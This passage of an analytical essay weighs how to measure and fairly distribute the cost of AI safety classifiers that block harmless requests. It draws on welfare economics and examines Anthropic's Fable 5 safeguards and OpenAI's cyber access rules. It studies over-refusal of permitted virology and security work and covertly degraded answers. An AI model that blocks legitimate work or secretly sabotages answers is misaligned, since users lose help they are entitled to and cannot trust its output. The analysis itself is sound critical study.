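A loss of at least 3.3 points on one benchmark chosen in advance would happen by chance 5% of the time. With 20 benchmarks, the chance that at least one shows such a loss is 64%. To bring the risk of a false alarm back to 5%, the developer would need a threshold of about 5.6 points. Both the risk and the required threshold would be lower if errors on the benchmarks tended to rise and fall together.

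The same thing happens when one loss is real. If safety training lowers one of the 20 scores by 4 points and doesn't change the others, the largest apparent loss averages 4.8 points. It belongs to the benchmark that really got worse only 56% of the time.

Small groups make this worse because their results vary most. Suppose a safeguard blocks 2% of harmless requests in every profession, and a developer tests 25 requests from each of 40 professions. There is a 98% chance that at least one profession will have a measured block rate of 8% or more. With 1,000 requests from each, the highest measured rate would average about 3%.

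### How to correct the worst case

The most dependable remedy, as with losses on single questions, is to find the worst case with one set of data and measure it with another. If the developer splits each of the 20 benchmarks in half, the standard error on each half rises to about 2.8 points. If there is no true loss, the largest measured loss in the first half averages 5.3 points, while the loss on the same benchmark in the second half averages zero. The second-half result is an unbiased estimate for the chosen benchmark, but it tends to understate the true worst case because another benchmark may have a larger true loss. Retesting the worst three or four benchmarks on new questions reduces the risk of missing it.

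Pooling uses the other results to correct an extreme one. It moves each measured loss towards the overall mean, and moves it further when the measurements are noisy:

corrected loss = mean loss + k × (measured loss − mean loss), with k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error and τ is the spread of the true losses. Suppose the mean loss is 1 point, σ is 2 and the measured losses have a standard deviation of 2.5. The total variance is 6.25, of which 4 is error, so τ² is 2.25 and k is 0.36. The formula then shrinks a measured loss of 6 points to 2.8. It suits losses that vary moderately around a common level. It is risky for a classifier that blocks most of one subject and nothing else, because it would understate the loss in that subject, which is the one that matters. It is safer to pool virology with other biology subjects than with philosophy.

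Because results from small groups are uncertain, pooling lowers their extreme results to get a better estimate, while the C/√n term that Sagawa and colleagues use raises their loss as a precaution. A developer could publish the pooled estimate and still use a cautious upper limit to decide whether a group needs more protection.

A minimum group size also prevents the most erratic results, but the developer should merge small groups with similar ones rather than drop them. With a minimum of 5% of users, Safeguard B's ten specialists would be too few to form a group. Dropping them would make B appear to cause no loss, even though the tail average over the worst 5% of users would still be 16%. If a small group is important in its own right, it is better to collect more data from it. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) found that real test data can, by chance, badly over- or underestimate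 performance in a subgroup, and offers synthetic data as a substitute. The synthetic data reduced the largest errors, though for a blocking classifier the invented requests would have to resemble what virologists really ask.

Tail averages reduce selection error less than one might expect. With 20 benchmarks and no true loss, the measured loss averages 2.7 points on the worst four, compared with 3.7 on the single worst. Averaging spreads the error over more cases, but those cases are still chosen by their results, so tail averages also need confirmation on new data.

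None of these corrections would remove the biology losses that the early classifiers on Fable 5 caused. In the small test of MMLU questions, the classifiers blocked every school biology question. If all eight subjects had the same 36% block rate, the chance of every question being blocked in at least one subject would be about one in 600,000.

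## Arguments for and against each measure

Safeguard A might block one request from each of 1,000 users, while Safeguard B blocks 80 of the 100 requests from each of ten specialists. B has the lower average loss, and A has the lower worst-case loss. Even a developer who knew every user's loss exactly would have to decide how to compare the two. Economists and philosophers have long argued about the same kind of choice in the distribution of income and medical care.

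### The average and the impartial observer

The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, defends the average with a thought experiment. Someone has to choose between two ways of running a society without knowing which of its n members she will be. Harsanyi assumes that she is making a moral choice only if she ignores her own position, that she should therefore give herself the same chance, 1/n, of being each person, and that a rational person facing risk picks the option with the highest expected utility. Utility here is a number for how much an outcome matters to the person who experiences it. Her expected utility is then

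(1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

which is the average utility of the members, so she picks the society with the highest average.

Under Safeguard A, this observer loses one request for certain. Under B, she has a 1% chance of losing 80, which is an expected loss of 0.8 requests. If every lost request is equally bad, she should choose B.

However, Harsanyi's argument supports maximizing average utility, not the average number of answered requests, so someone can accept it and still reject the block rate as a measure of cost. The observer should choose A if losing 80 requests is more than 100 times as bad as losing one, and it may well be. A specialist who loses 80 requests might give up on the system and so lose the other 20. The expected loss under B would then be one request, the same as under A, and any further harm, such as an abandoned project, would make A better.

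A developer could ask users whether they would rather lose one request for certain or take a 1% chance of losing 80. Harsanyi would treat the answers as evidence of how much each loss matters to them. The philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* Harsanyi was reviewing, objected that such choices mainly show people's attitudes to gambling, and that these attitudes have no moral significance. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses a similar objection, that utility numbers derived from such choices support utilitarianism only if they are connected to well-being. A user who refuses the gamble might think losing 80 requests would be disastrous, or she might just dislike uncertainty, so the developer would also have to ask why she refused.

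### Whether the winners could compensate the losers

In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that avoids comparing different people's satisfaction. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. According to the *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor's example was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread.

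If a developer replaces A with B, 990 users gain one request each and ten specialists lose 79 more each. If each request is worth $1 to its sender, the users gain $990 and the specialists lose $790, for a net gain of $200. The change would produce a net loss if the specialists valued each request at more than about $1.25.

The obvious objection is that nobody pays the specialists the $790. Kaldor considered actual payment a political question, on which economists had no special authority. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) admitted that reforms without compensation had left "a roll of victims", and advised economists to consider each reform together with a way to compensate for the losses.

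Trusted access could compensate the users who lose from a safeguard. If the developer vetted the ten specialists and lifted all but one of the 80 blocks on each, B would leave nobody worse off than A and 990 people better off, as long as no attacker got through the vetting. *Pigou Creates Losers* finds that full compensation isn't feasible for a petrol tax, because a government can't predict each household's burden well enough from what it knows about the household. A specialist's losses under B are easier to predict because they depend on her subject, but a vetting programme could still miss an independent researcher.

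Measuring losses in money also favours people who have more of it. *Is Efficiency Biased?* (Liscow, 2018) retells an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Derek is poor and would sell a book he loves for $2, while Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for it, though he cares little about it. By the compensation test, the government should take the book from Derek and give it to Amartya. Similarly, replacing A with B fails the test if the ten specialists work for a drug company and would want $10 for each lost request. It passes if they are graduate students who would accept 50 cents, although the students may need the answers just as much.

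The test can even give contradictory results. The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that both a change and its reversal can pass when the change increases the supply of one good and reduces that of another. A new safeguard that allows more coding help and less chemistry help is such a change.

### Whether losses even out over many decisions

Defenders of the test reply that people who lose from one policy will gain from others. Hicks argued in 1941 that if a society adopted every policy that passed the test, almost everyone would probably be better off in the long run.

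In *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, Zerbe and Scott tested this idea by simulating series of up to 100 public projects. Each project's benefits exceeded its costs and went to people chosen at random. After about 20 projects, roughly 90% of people had gained overall, but more projects didn't raise that share. They attribute this ceiling to the simulated tax system, in which the top 10% of earners paid about 70% of each project's costs. They acknowledge that real benefits and costs don't fall at random.

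Even if they did, the losses from safeguards could take a very long time to even out. Suppose a developer repeatedly chooses B over A, each decision covers another 100 requests per user, and chance picks a new group of ten to bear the losses each time. After 100 decisions, 26% of users have lost more than they would have under A. The share is still 21% after 1,000 decisions and falls below 1% only after about 10,000. If the same ten people bear the losses every time, each has lost 8,000 requests after 100 decisions, compared with 100 under A, and the gap widens with every further decision.

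Liscow makes the same distinction between policies whose effects may even out and policies that systematically favour one group. Classifiers that block by subject are the second kind. Anthropic's biology classifier, for example, still diverted virologists' requests after the August 2026 update.

A post at Econlib (2009) describes a fallback argument that even people who end up losing could have expected beforehand to gain. That may be true of a child who, much like Harsanyi's impartial observer, doesn't yet know what her career will be, but a working virologist already knows whether she fares better or worse than average.

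### The worst-off user

Rawls objected that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person. Someone can sensibly accept pain at the dentist for the sake of healthy teeth, because she gets both the pain and the benefit. But under Safeguard B, ten people bear the losses and 990 others get the benefit. In Rawls's view, adding the gains and losses together ignores that these are separate people.

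Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own positions, but he argued that they should not assign probabilities to those positions without evidence. He thought they should instead follow maximin, the idea behind max-min fairness, and choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. By this rule, A is better than B.

Harsanyi replies that anyone who follows maximin behaves as if she were certain to be the worst-off person. But an observer doesn't need that certainty to choose A over B. If all lost requests are equally bad, she only has to put her chance of being a specialist above 1.25%, when it is actually 1%.

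A harder test for maximin is a Safeguard E that blocks 79 requests from every user. By maximin, E is better than B, because its worst-off users lose 79 requests instead of 80. Choosing E over B would block ten fewer requests from the specialists in total and 78,210 more from everyone else. Harsanyi gives similar examples. In one, an extremely expensive treatment slightly helps a person with a severe learning disability, and society can pay for it only by denying higher education to some of its most gifted members. Maximin requires the treatment no matter how many people lose their education.

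The complaint about separate persons doesn't commit anyone to choosing E. A specialist could object that she loses one more request under B than under E, but each of the other 990 users could object that they lose 79 more under E than under B. If we compare these objections one person at a time, B is better than E, and A is better than B. Maximin gives a different result because it depends only on where people end up, not on how much each person gains or loses.

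*Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) separates the standard of fairness from the rule for making choices under uncertainty. This distinction weakens Harsanyi's best-known example, in which a follower of maximin turns down an excellent job in Chicago because the plane might crash, but it does not weaken the objection that E raises.

Rawls also replied that maximin was for large-scale matters, not for how a doctor treats patients or a university treats students. Harsanyi answered that a health service might have to choose between hundreds of thousands of patients, and asked how many people had to be involved before moral principles changed. That is a good reply if Rawls's limit is about size. But Rawls designed his thought experiment for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry calls "the most basic principles of social and political justice",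 so the limit is better understood as being about the kind of institution. A company's classifier settings seem closer to a university's rules than to a constitution.

The worst-off user of a chatbot is also unlikely to be among the worst-off members of society, whom Rawls wanted to protect. A virologist who loses 80% of the system's help may still have a secure, well-paid job. A developer can use maximin to choose a safeguard, but would need to justify that choice with reasons other than Rawls's.

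### Giving the worse off some priority

Many people would give the specialists' losses extra weight without letting them override everything else. This view, known as prioritarianism, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it is. The economist Anthony Atkinson developed a way to set the strength of that priority with one number, ε, called inequality aversion. If xᵢ is the share of usefulness that user i retains, the equally-distributed equivalent is

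EDE = [(1/n) × Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

or the geometric mean when ε is 1. The EDE is the share that would be just as good as the actual distribution if every user retained it.

Under A, everyone retains 0.99, so the EDE is 0.99 whatever the value of ε. Under B, 990 users retain 1.0 and ten retain 0.2. With ε at 0.5, we take the square root of each user's share (giving 1 or 0.447), average the roots over all users (0.9945) and square that average to get 0.989.

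| Inequality aversion ε | EDE under A | EDE under B | Better safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 0.990 | 0.992 | B |
| 0.36 | 0.990 | 0.990 | About equal |
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.989 | A |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 0.990 | 0.984 | A |
| 2 (harmonic mean) | 0.990 | 0.962 | A |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.334 | A |

As ε grows, the EDE under B approaches 0.2, the share that the worst-off users retain.

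A small gain to someone who retains a share x counts x^(−ε) times as much as the same gain to someone who has lost nothing. For a specialist who retains 0.2, the gain counts 1.8 times as much when ε is 0.36 and five times as much when ε is 1. Even mild priority for those who have lost more is therefore enough to make A better, partly because the two averages are so close. If B blocked only 50 requests from each specialist, it would remain better until ε reached about 2.

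This approach also avoids the extreme result of maximin, because it ranks Safeguard E, which leaves everyone with 0.21, above B only if ε is above about 95. Levelling down never raises the EDE, which falls whenever anyone loses. Tail averages are another compromise between the average and the worst case, but they leave out everyone outside the tail.

The main difficulty with the EDE is choosing ε. Data on blocked requests can't show how much priority the worse off should get, though some governments use similar weights for income. Instead of choosing a value, a developer could publish the ε at which the ranking changes, here 0.36, and let readers judge whether they would give the worse off more priority than that. When ε is 1 or more, the EDE also shares the geometric mean's weakness that a single zero makes the result zero.

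Prioritarians could also object that a retained share doesn't show how well off someone is. Suppose the full system is worth $10,000 a year to a virologist and $500 to a student. If a safety measure leaves the virologist with 20% of that value, she still gets $2,000, four times what the student gets from the full system. Yet she counts as far worse off than the student under the formula, because it sets each person's full benefit to 1.

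### When small losses don't add up

According to a view called limited aggregation, no number of trivial losses can outweigh one serious loss, but enough slightly less serious losses can. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) starts from the common judgements that we should save one person from death even if a multitude then suffers a very minor harm, and that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden even if one other person dies. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended a similar view in 1998.

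Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, proposes adding up only the claims that are relevant to the strongest competing claim. A claim is relevant if we could sympathise with a person who put it ahead of the strongest one. It would be hard to sympathise with a novelist who put one lost request ahead of a virologist's 79, so by this test the claims of the 990 other users don't count, and A is the better safeguard.

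The result would be the same with 10 million users and only ten specialists. Safeguard A would block 10 million requests, and B would still block 800. If each blocked request took a minute to reword, A would use 19 years of people's time to protect ten users. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the specialists' losses are. Limited aggregation is most convincing when the strongest claim is about life or health, and losing most of the use of a software tool is rarely as serious.

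Limited aggregation also needs a cut-off, and a small change in losses near it can reverse the result. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as large as the strongest one. If the alternative to B blocks seven requests from each ordinary user and none from the specialists, the ordinary users' losses don't count, so the alternative is better. If it blocks eight from each ordinary user, their 7,920 lost requests count and outweigh B's 800, so B is better.

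A more serious problem appears when a developer makes many decisions one at a time. Suppose she chooses 80 times between a safeguard like A, which blocks one more request from every user, and one like B, which blocks 80 requests from each of ten users. All the safeguards affect the same 100 requests per user, and each B-type safeguard would affect a different ten people. Limited aggregation favours the A-type safeguard each time, so after 80 decisions every user has lost 80 requests. If she had chosen the B-type safeguard every time, 800 users would have lost 80 requests and the other 200 would have lost none. The A-type choices are therefore worse for 200 people and better for nobody. Maximin leads to the same mistake if she applies it to each decision separately. She can avoid it by judging the 80 safeguards as a package.

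### Comparing one person's loss with another's

All these measures depend on some comparison between people, but they don't all need the same one:

| Measure | What an analyst must be able to compare |
|---|---|
| Average loss | How large one person's loss is relative to another's |
| Worst-case loss | Which person ends up worst off |
| Atkinson's EDE | How well off people are in proportion to each other |
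| Limited aggregation | How large the losses are, and which are too small to count |

The loss table makes these comparisons by assuming that losing half the system's usefulness matters equally to a student and a virologist. Despite their other disagreements, Harsanyi and Rawls both rejected a similar method, which treats the highest possible utility as the same for everyone and the lowest as the same for everyone, because it depends on arbitrary moral assumptions.

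Hicks doubted that anyone could compare different people's well-being scientifically. He likened it to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles, and pointed out that equal weights are only one possible choice. Harsanyi thought we make these comparisons all the time, for example when we decide which friend most needs our help. His method is to imagine having both the other person's circumstances and her tastes. To judge a dormitory menu full of fish, we should ask whether the students like fish, not whether we do. He accepted that such judgements are often wrong but denied that they are meaningless.

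To compare a student's loss with a virologist's, an analyst could ask what each needed the answer for, how long it took to find another source and what happened in the meantime. A student whose request is blocked the night before an exam may lose more than a virologist who can ask a colleague. Rough estimates may be enough for the original example, because A has the lower total loss if a specialist's lost request matters more than about 1.25 times as much as anyone else's. With 10 million users, the ratio would have to exceed about 12,500, which is much harder to judge.

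Some economists refuse to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Murray Rothbard allowed economists to call a change an improvement only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. By that standard, neither A nor B is better, since 990 users prefer B and ten prefer A. *A Limited Defense of Efficiency against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* shows how restrictive the standard is by pointing out that even a ban on dumping toxic waste in a lake would fail it, because the ban harms the factory owner.

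If the analyst knows only how each user ranks the safeguards, she could hold a vote. B would win by 990 to 10, and would still win if it blocked every request the specialists sent. With three safeguards, pairwise votes can also fail to produce an overall winner. If a third of users rank them 1-2-3, a third 2-3-1 and a third 3-1-2, majorities prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules can't fully solve this problem. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking if it must also rank one option above another whenever everyone does, compare any two options only by how people rank those two, and not simply copy one person's ranking.

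Amartya Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't remove the difficulty if the measurements can't be compared between people. An analyst who can judge only who is worse off than whom can use maximin, but to use the average she has to compare the sizes of people's gains and losses. Harsanyi himself thought maximin could be a useful approximation in designing income taxes, because it requires fewer detailed comparisons.

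## How the measures bear on decisions by labs and governments

A classifier scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which it starts to block. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The choice of threshold therefore depends partly on how the developer adds up the harmless requests that get blocked.

### Thresholds and caps

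Let p be the probability that a request with a given score is harmful, H the damage from answering a harmful request, and c the loss from blocking a harmless one. Blocking does more good than harm when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × c, which means when

p > c / (c + H)

If H is 10,000 times c, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. If she decides that a lost request matters five times as much to a specialist who has already lost most of the system's help, the cut-off for that specialist's requests rises to about 1 in 2,000. Having a weaker model answer blocked requests lowers the cut-off. If its answers are 70% as useful, c shrinks to 30% of its original value and the cut-off falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 33,000, so a developer with a good fallback model can justify blocking more.

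Few developers can quantify H. They can instead set a cap on false positives and catch as many harmful requests as the cap allows, as Sharma and colleagues did with the first Constitutional Classifiers. The result then depends on how they count false positives. Safeguard A blocks one of the 100 requests from each of 1,000 users, and Safeguard B blocks 80 of the 100 from each of ten specialists. B blocks fewer requests in total (800 versus 1,000) but far more per affected user.

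| Cap | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.9% of all requests | 1%, fails | 0.8%, passes |
| At most 10% of any user's requests | 1%, passes | 80%, fails |

A has to release 100 of its 1,000 blocked requests to meet the cap on the average, while B has to release 700 of its 800, or 70 from each specialist, to meet the cap per user. If every released request carried the same risk, fixing B would add seven times as much risk as fixing A. But B's 700 requests come from ten people, whom the developer can identify.

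A cap of 0.9% on the average block rate allows a developer to block a whole subject if it makes up less than 0.9% of traffic. A per-user cap gives an attacker who poses as a specialist the same limit on blocks as a real specialist, so a developer can't safely enforce it on every account. The developer could enforce it for vetted users and use it as a target when reviewing a sample of everyone else. The per-user cap would also need to apply only to users who have made a minimum number of requests, because one block in five requests is already a rate of 20%.

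### Exemptions, narrower rules and better classifiers

Safeguard B's low average and heavy burden on a few people suggest using exemptions or narrower rules. If vetting takes an hour per person, ten hours would restore 800 requests under B, while under A it would take 1,000 hours to restore 1,000 requests. Narrower rules wouldn't help A much either if its mistakes aren't concentrated in particular subjects. Reducing A's burden requires a classifier that makes fewer mistakes.

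The choice between a narrower rule and an exemption depends on whether the blocked request would be dangerous if someone else made it. A question about natural selection in giraffes is harmless whoever asks it, so a narrower rule should allow it. Some of a virologist's questions would also help an attacker, so allowing them only for the virologist requires an exemption based on who is asking.

Exemptions also affect the measures differently. If a vetting programme approves seven of the ten specialists, B's average loss falls from 0.8% to 0.24%, but its worst-case loss stays at 80% until the last specialist is approved. The number of legitimate users above the 10% cap falls from ten to three, which makes it a better guide to the programme's progress.

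### The decisions on Fable 5

Anthropic changed the safeguards on Fable 5 several times in 2026, and usually published something about the cost to users:

| Date | Decision | What Anthropic published about the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Divert most biology and chemistry requests | Fallback in under 5% of sessions, for all classifiers together |
| 9 June | Secretly limit help with building frontier models | 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in under 0.1% of organisations |
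| 10–11 June | Make those limits visible | A warning of more false positives |
| 12 June | Suspend the model after US export controls | An apology for the disruption |
| 1 July | Restore it with a new cybersecurity classifier | A warning of more flags in routine coding |
| 7 August | Narrow the biology rules | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Narrow the cybersecurity rules for Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code |

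Anthropic warned users when a change to the classifiers was going to block more harmless requests, but it gave a percentage only when a change was going to block fewer. It may not have had reliable measurements at the time of the warnings, but readers can't tell from these figures whether users were better or worse off in September than in June.

#### Blocking biology at launch

Anthropic blocked so much biology mainly because it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In August, it added that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

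Compared with that delay, broad blocking is hard to fault. A biologist would have had Opus 4.8 for her work either way, and everyone else got a better model sooner, so the decision passes even the maximin test. The blogger thezvi makes a similar argument in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that using Opus all the time was the practical alternative to using it 5% of the time.

The decision looks weaker when compared with a launch that included exemptions for specialists. In June, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers to a trusted access programme within weeks. On 1 September, it reported that it had enrolled its first participants and would open enrolment more widely "soon". Most professional biologists therefore waited at least twelve weeks for an exemption, the remedy that best fits a heavy burden on a few people.

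#### The hidden limits

Anthropic had kept its limits on frontier model development hidden because it could target them narrowly, with very few false positives. But a count of false positives leaves out users who got a normal answer but couldn't be sure it was normal. thezvi argues that visible limits would do less damage even if they triggered ten times as often, because users wouldn't have to wonder whether the system had sabotaged an odd-looking answer.

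A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the hidden limits make 0.03% of answers worthless and users doubt another 3% (thezvi's illustration, not a measurement). If extra checking reduces the value of each doubted answer by 1%, doubts reduce total value as much as the limits do. Visible limits on 0.3% of requests, with fallback answers 70% as useful, would reduce total value by 0.09%. They become the better choice once checking reduces the value of each doubted answer by more than 2%.

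The day after launch, Anthropic said that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). By its own account, the company accepted a possible rise in the average rate of false positives so that users would know when the limits applied to them.

Anthropic's motives are harder to establish. In the system card, it wrote that it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. It also pointed out that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser whom Goldman quotes, said the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. thezvi suspects a mixture of commercial and safety motives. The documents show that Anthropic had both a safety argument and a commercial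 interest, but not which mattered more. The reversal came amid fierce criticism, much of it about secrecy, so it is weak evidence of whether 0.03% was acceptable.

#### The export controls

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

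A restriction on one group had therefore left every user without the model for 19 days, or 5.2% of a year. Someone who used Fable 5 evenly through the year would lose about as many sessions to the suspension as to a year of fallbacks at the launch rate. They could still use Opus 4.8 in both cases. The suspension affected novelists as much as virologists, whereas the fallbacks affected virologists more.

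*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government cited national security and feared that hostile actors could get past the model's safeguards. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a weakness in those safeguards. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, and found that they could produce the same results. This suggests that the weakness added little danger, though Anthropic was assessing its own product. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that cybersecurity experts warned the restriction could backfire because defenders and attackers use the same tools.

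Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported behaviour in over 99% of cases. Anthropic did not say how often it blocks harmless requests, but Mercor's tests in July suggest that the harmless work most affected was finding faults in running systems.

The new classifier came before the controls ended, but Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to future models, computing power for research and faster reports of weaknesses. The public statements don't show how much each of these contributed to ending the controls. Bove suggests that Anthropic's plans for a stock market listing gave it another reason to avoid open hostility with the government, which is a reasonable guess about motive but isn't in the record.

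#### The August and September updates

Anthropic consulted internal and outside experts on the new biology rules in its August update. It said in August that the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by 85%, but in September it gave that figure for fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Since professional research stayed blocked, both descriptions can be accurate only if elementary questions had caused nearly all the fallbacks.

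Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1 describes the September figure of 60% first as the cut in cybersecurity false positives and later as the average cut in interventions per Claude Code session. Interventions include correct blocks, and some of the drop came from newly allowing searches of source code for vulnerabilities. For example, if interventions fell from 100 to 40, and 35 of the 60 eliminated involved such searches, only the other 25 would reflect a more accurate classifier.

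The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, blocking a penetration tester who has a client's permission is never a false positive, because Anthropic intends to block penetration testing. Under the definition used here, every such block is a false positive. A developer could reduce false positives to zero by its own definition while specialists lost as much as before.

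Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs whose source code the user doesn't have. Anthropic reasons that attackers use this technique more often than defenders do. The rule is probably sensible for most requests, but it hinders people such as a researcher who checks the safety of a medical device without the manufacturer's help.

To measure the effect on defenders, Anthropic had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions in cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Using other models' traffic is a good choice because it can include people who had stopped using Fable 5. There is some evidence that people wanted alternatives. In Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between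 models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His company benefits when people use several models, so this is weak evidence about customers in general.

### Worst-case threats and average costs

Developers usually judge threats by the worst case and the burden on users by the average. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of methods for getting past safeguards. The four proposed criteria are how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the gain applies to, how much effort an attack then takes and how easily others could find the method. None covers the burden a fix would place on legitimate users. When developers do describe that burden, they tend to use averages, as in *Cybersecurity checks*, where OpenAI says it expects its safeguards to affect "only a small portion of traffic".

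The best argument for treating harm from misuse differently from harm to users is that nobody can undo a catastrophe. Most attempts at misuse do little damage, so studying a typical attempt would not reveal the risk of one that could kill many people. A developer can often reverse the harm to users, as Anthropic partly did when it restored help with everyday biology after two months.

There is also some evidence of the danger. In an exercise Anthropic describes in the system card, six biologists, each working with an expert in language models, used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams finished in 16 hours. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams with one. Six teams are too few to establish much, and the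 task was defensive, but a developer could reasonably worry about the same help going to an attacker.

A worst case gives a developer no reason to stop tightening a safeguard. In the threshold formula, the cut-off approaches zero as H grows, until the developer blocks anything with even the slightest chance of being harmful. Measuring the average cost won't stop the developer from blocking too much in a small field such as virology, because blocking all of it would barely raise the average.

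The asymmetry also means that some harm to security is recorded only as lost answers. When a safeguard blocks a defender, an attack may succeed as a result. Suppose a safeguard prevents ten attacks a year but slows defenders enough for four others to succeed, for a net reduction of six. A developer who counts only the ten, and records the defenders' losses as a tiny share of requests, will overestimate the safeguard's benefit. Hugging Face's usual model refused to help investigate a break-in, which shows that such delays can happen, but nobody has measured how often they let an attack succeed.

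An average across all sessions is also easy to misread as the rate for one profession. Varin Khera, a security company's technology chief, told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had reported a false positive rate of roughly 5% for Fable 5, but that legitimate security requests triggered the safeguards much more often in his company's tests. The 5% was an upper limit on the share of all sessions with a fallback, whether or not the request was harmless. Anthropic's figure and Khera's test results can both be correct, because most sessions have nothing to do with security.

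A developer could keep the worst-case standard for threats and still treat users more fairly. It would count only the harm that an attacker couldn't cause with the fallback model or another company's system, which is close to Anthropic's criterion of capability gain. It would then compare that harm with the tail average of users' losses, including any attacks that defenders fail to stop. The possible harm from a biological weapon might still outweigh those losses, but the developer could use the tail average to decide which people to exempt first.

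### Rerouting, suspension and trusted access at OpenAI

OpenAI has responded to suspicious cybersecurity requests in several ways, and the harm from a mistake depends on the response. When it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it rerouted some requests in its coding tool, Codex, to the less capable GPT-5.2, much as Anthropic does with fallback.

According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily suspend API developers' access to its most cyber-capable models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the customer's requests identify the person who sent each one, OpenAI can suspend that person alone, after warnings and a human review. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation. Anyone who needs access back before a seven-day period ends can appeal.

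Suppose OpenAI wrongly flags one person at a customer with 1,000 users, and nobody appeals successfully:

| Response | Loss |
|---|---|
| Reroute one request | Part of one answer |
| Block one request | One answer |
| Suspend one user | 7 user-days |
| Suspend the organisation | 7,000 user-days |

A count of suspensions or of affected organisations would show one in each of the last two rows. Only a count of users shows that one mistake did a thousand times as much damage as the other. The identifiers are a small burden by comparison, though they require the customer to tell its users apart.

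Suspension has an advantage over blocking single requests because it can respond to a pattern of activity. An attacker may split a job into many requests that each look harmless, and a threshold on total activity can detect the pattern. Users who do nothing suspicious lose nothing unless a colleague triggers a suspension of the whole organisation. But a suspended user also loses help with ordinary work that no classifier would have blocked, so suspension is a poor response to a single ambiguous request. Customers whose data OpenAI does not retain can face both measures, because OpenAI also blocks individual requests from them.

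OpenAI also offers trusted access. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work", because a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from the code's owner or from an intruder. The company also committed $10 million in API credits to cyber defence.

The exemptions are narrow. Under OpenAI's later rules, approval for the programme's Daybreak Blue level covers only a particular person or service, in a particular organisation and project, using a particular model and product. Daybreak Red, which covers specialist models, needs separate approval. A security analyst with access in one project might therefore lose it when she moves to another. Narrow approvals limit what an attacker can do with a stolen account, but they also mean that counting approved people overstates how much work the programme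 restores.

In September, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so a vetted researcher elsewhere could not yet use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* later invited life scientists and security teams to apply for advanced capabilities. To judge either company's programme, a reader would need to know how many eligible people applied, how many got in, how long they waited and how many of their requests the remaining safeguards block.

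### What governments ask for

Governments also have to choose between a total and its distribution. US agencies that analyse the benefits and costs of major regulations follow Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget. A revision in November 2023 allowed them to give more weight to money that goes to poorer people:

weight = (group's median income / US median income)^(−1.4)

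A dollar counts 2.6 times as much for a group with half the median income as it does for a group at the median, and 0.38 times as much for a group with twice the median. The formula for these weights has the same form as the one behind Atkinson's measure with ε set at 1.4, but it uses income instead of the share of usefulness a person keeps.

That difference can reverse the result for A and B. At $1 per request, replacing A with B brings ordinary users $990 and costs the specialists $790. Suppose ordinary users earn the median income. If the specialists earn twice as much, their weighted loss is about $300, which makes B even better. If they are students on half the median income, their weighted loss is about $2,080, and A is better. Income weights would count the loss of a well-paid virologist lightly even if she lost most of the system's help, whereas weights based on lost usefulness would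 count it heavily.

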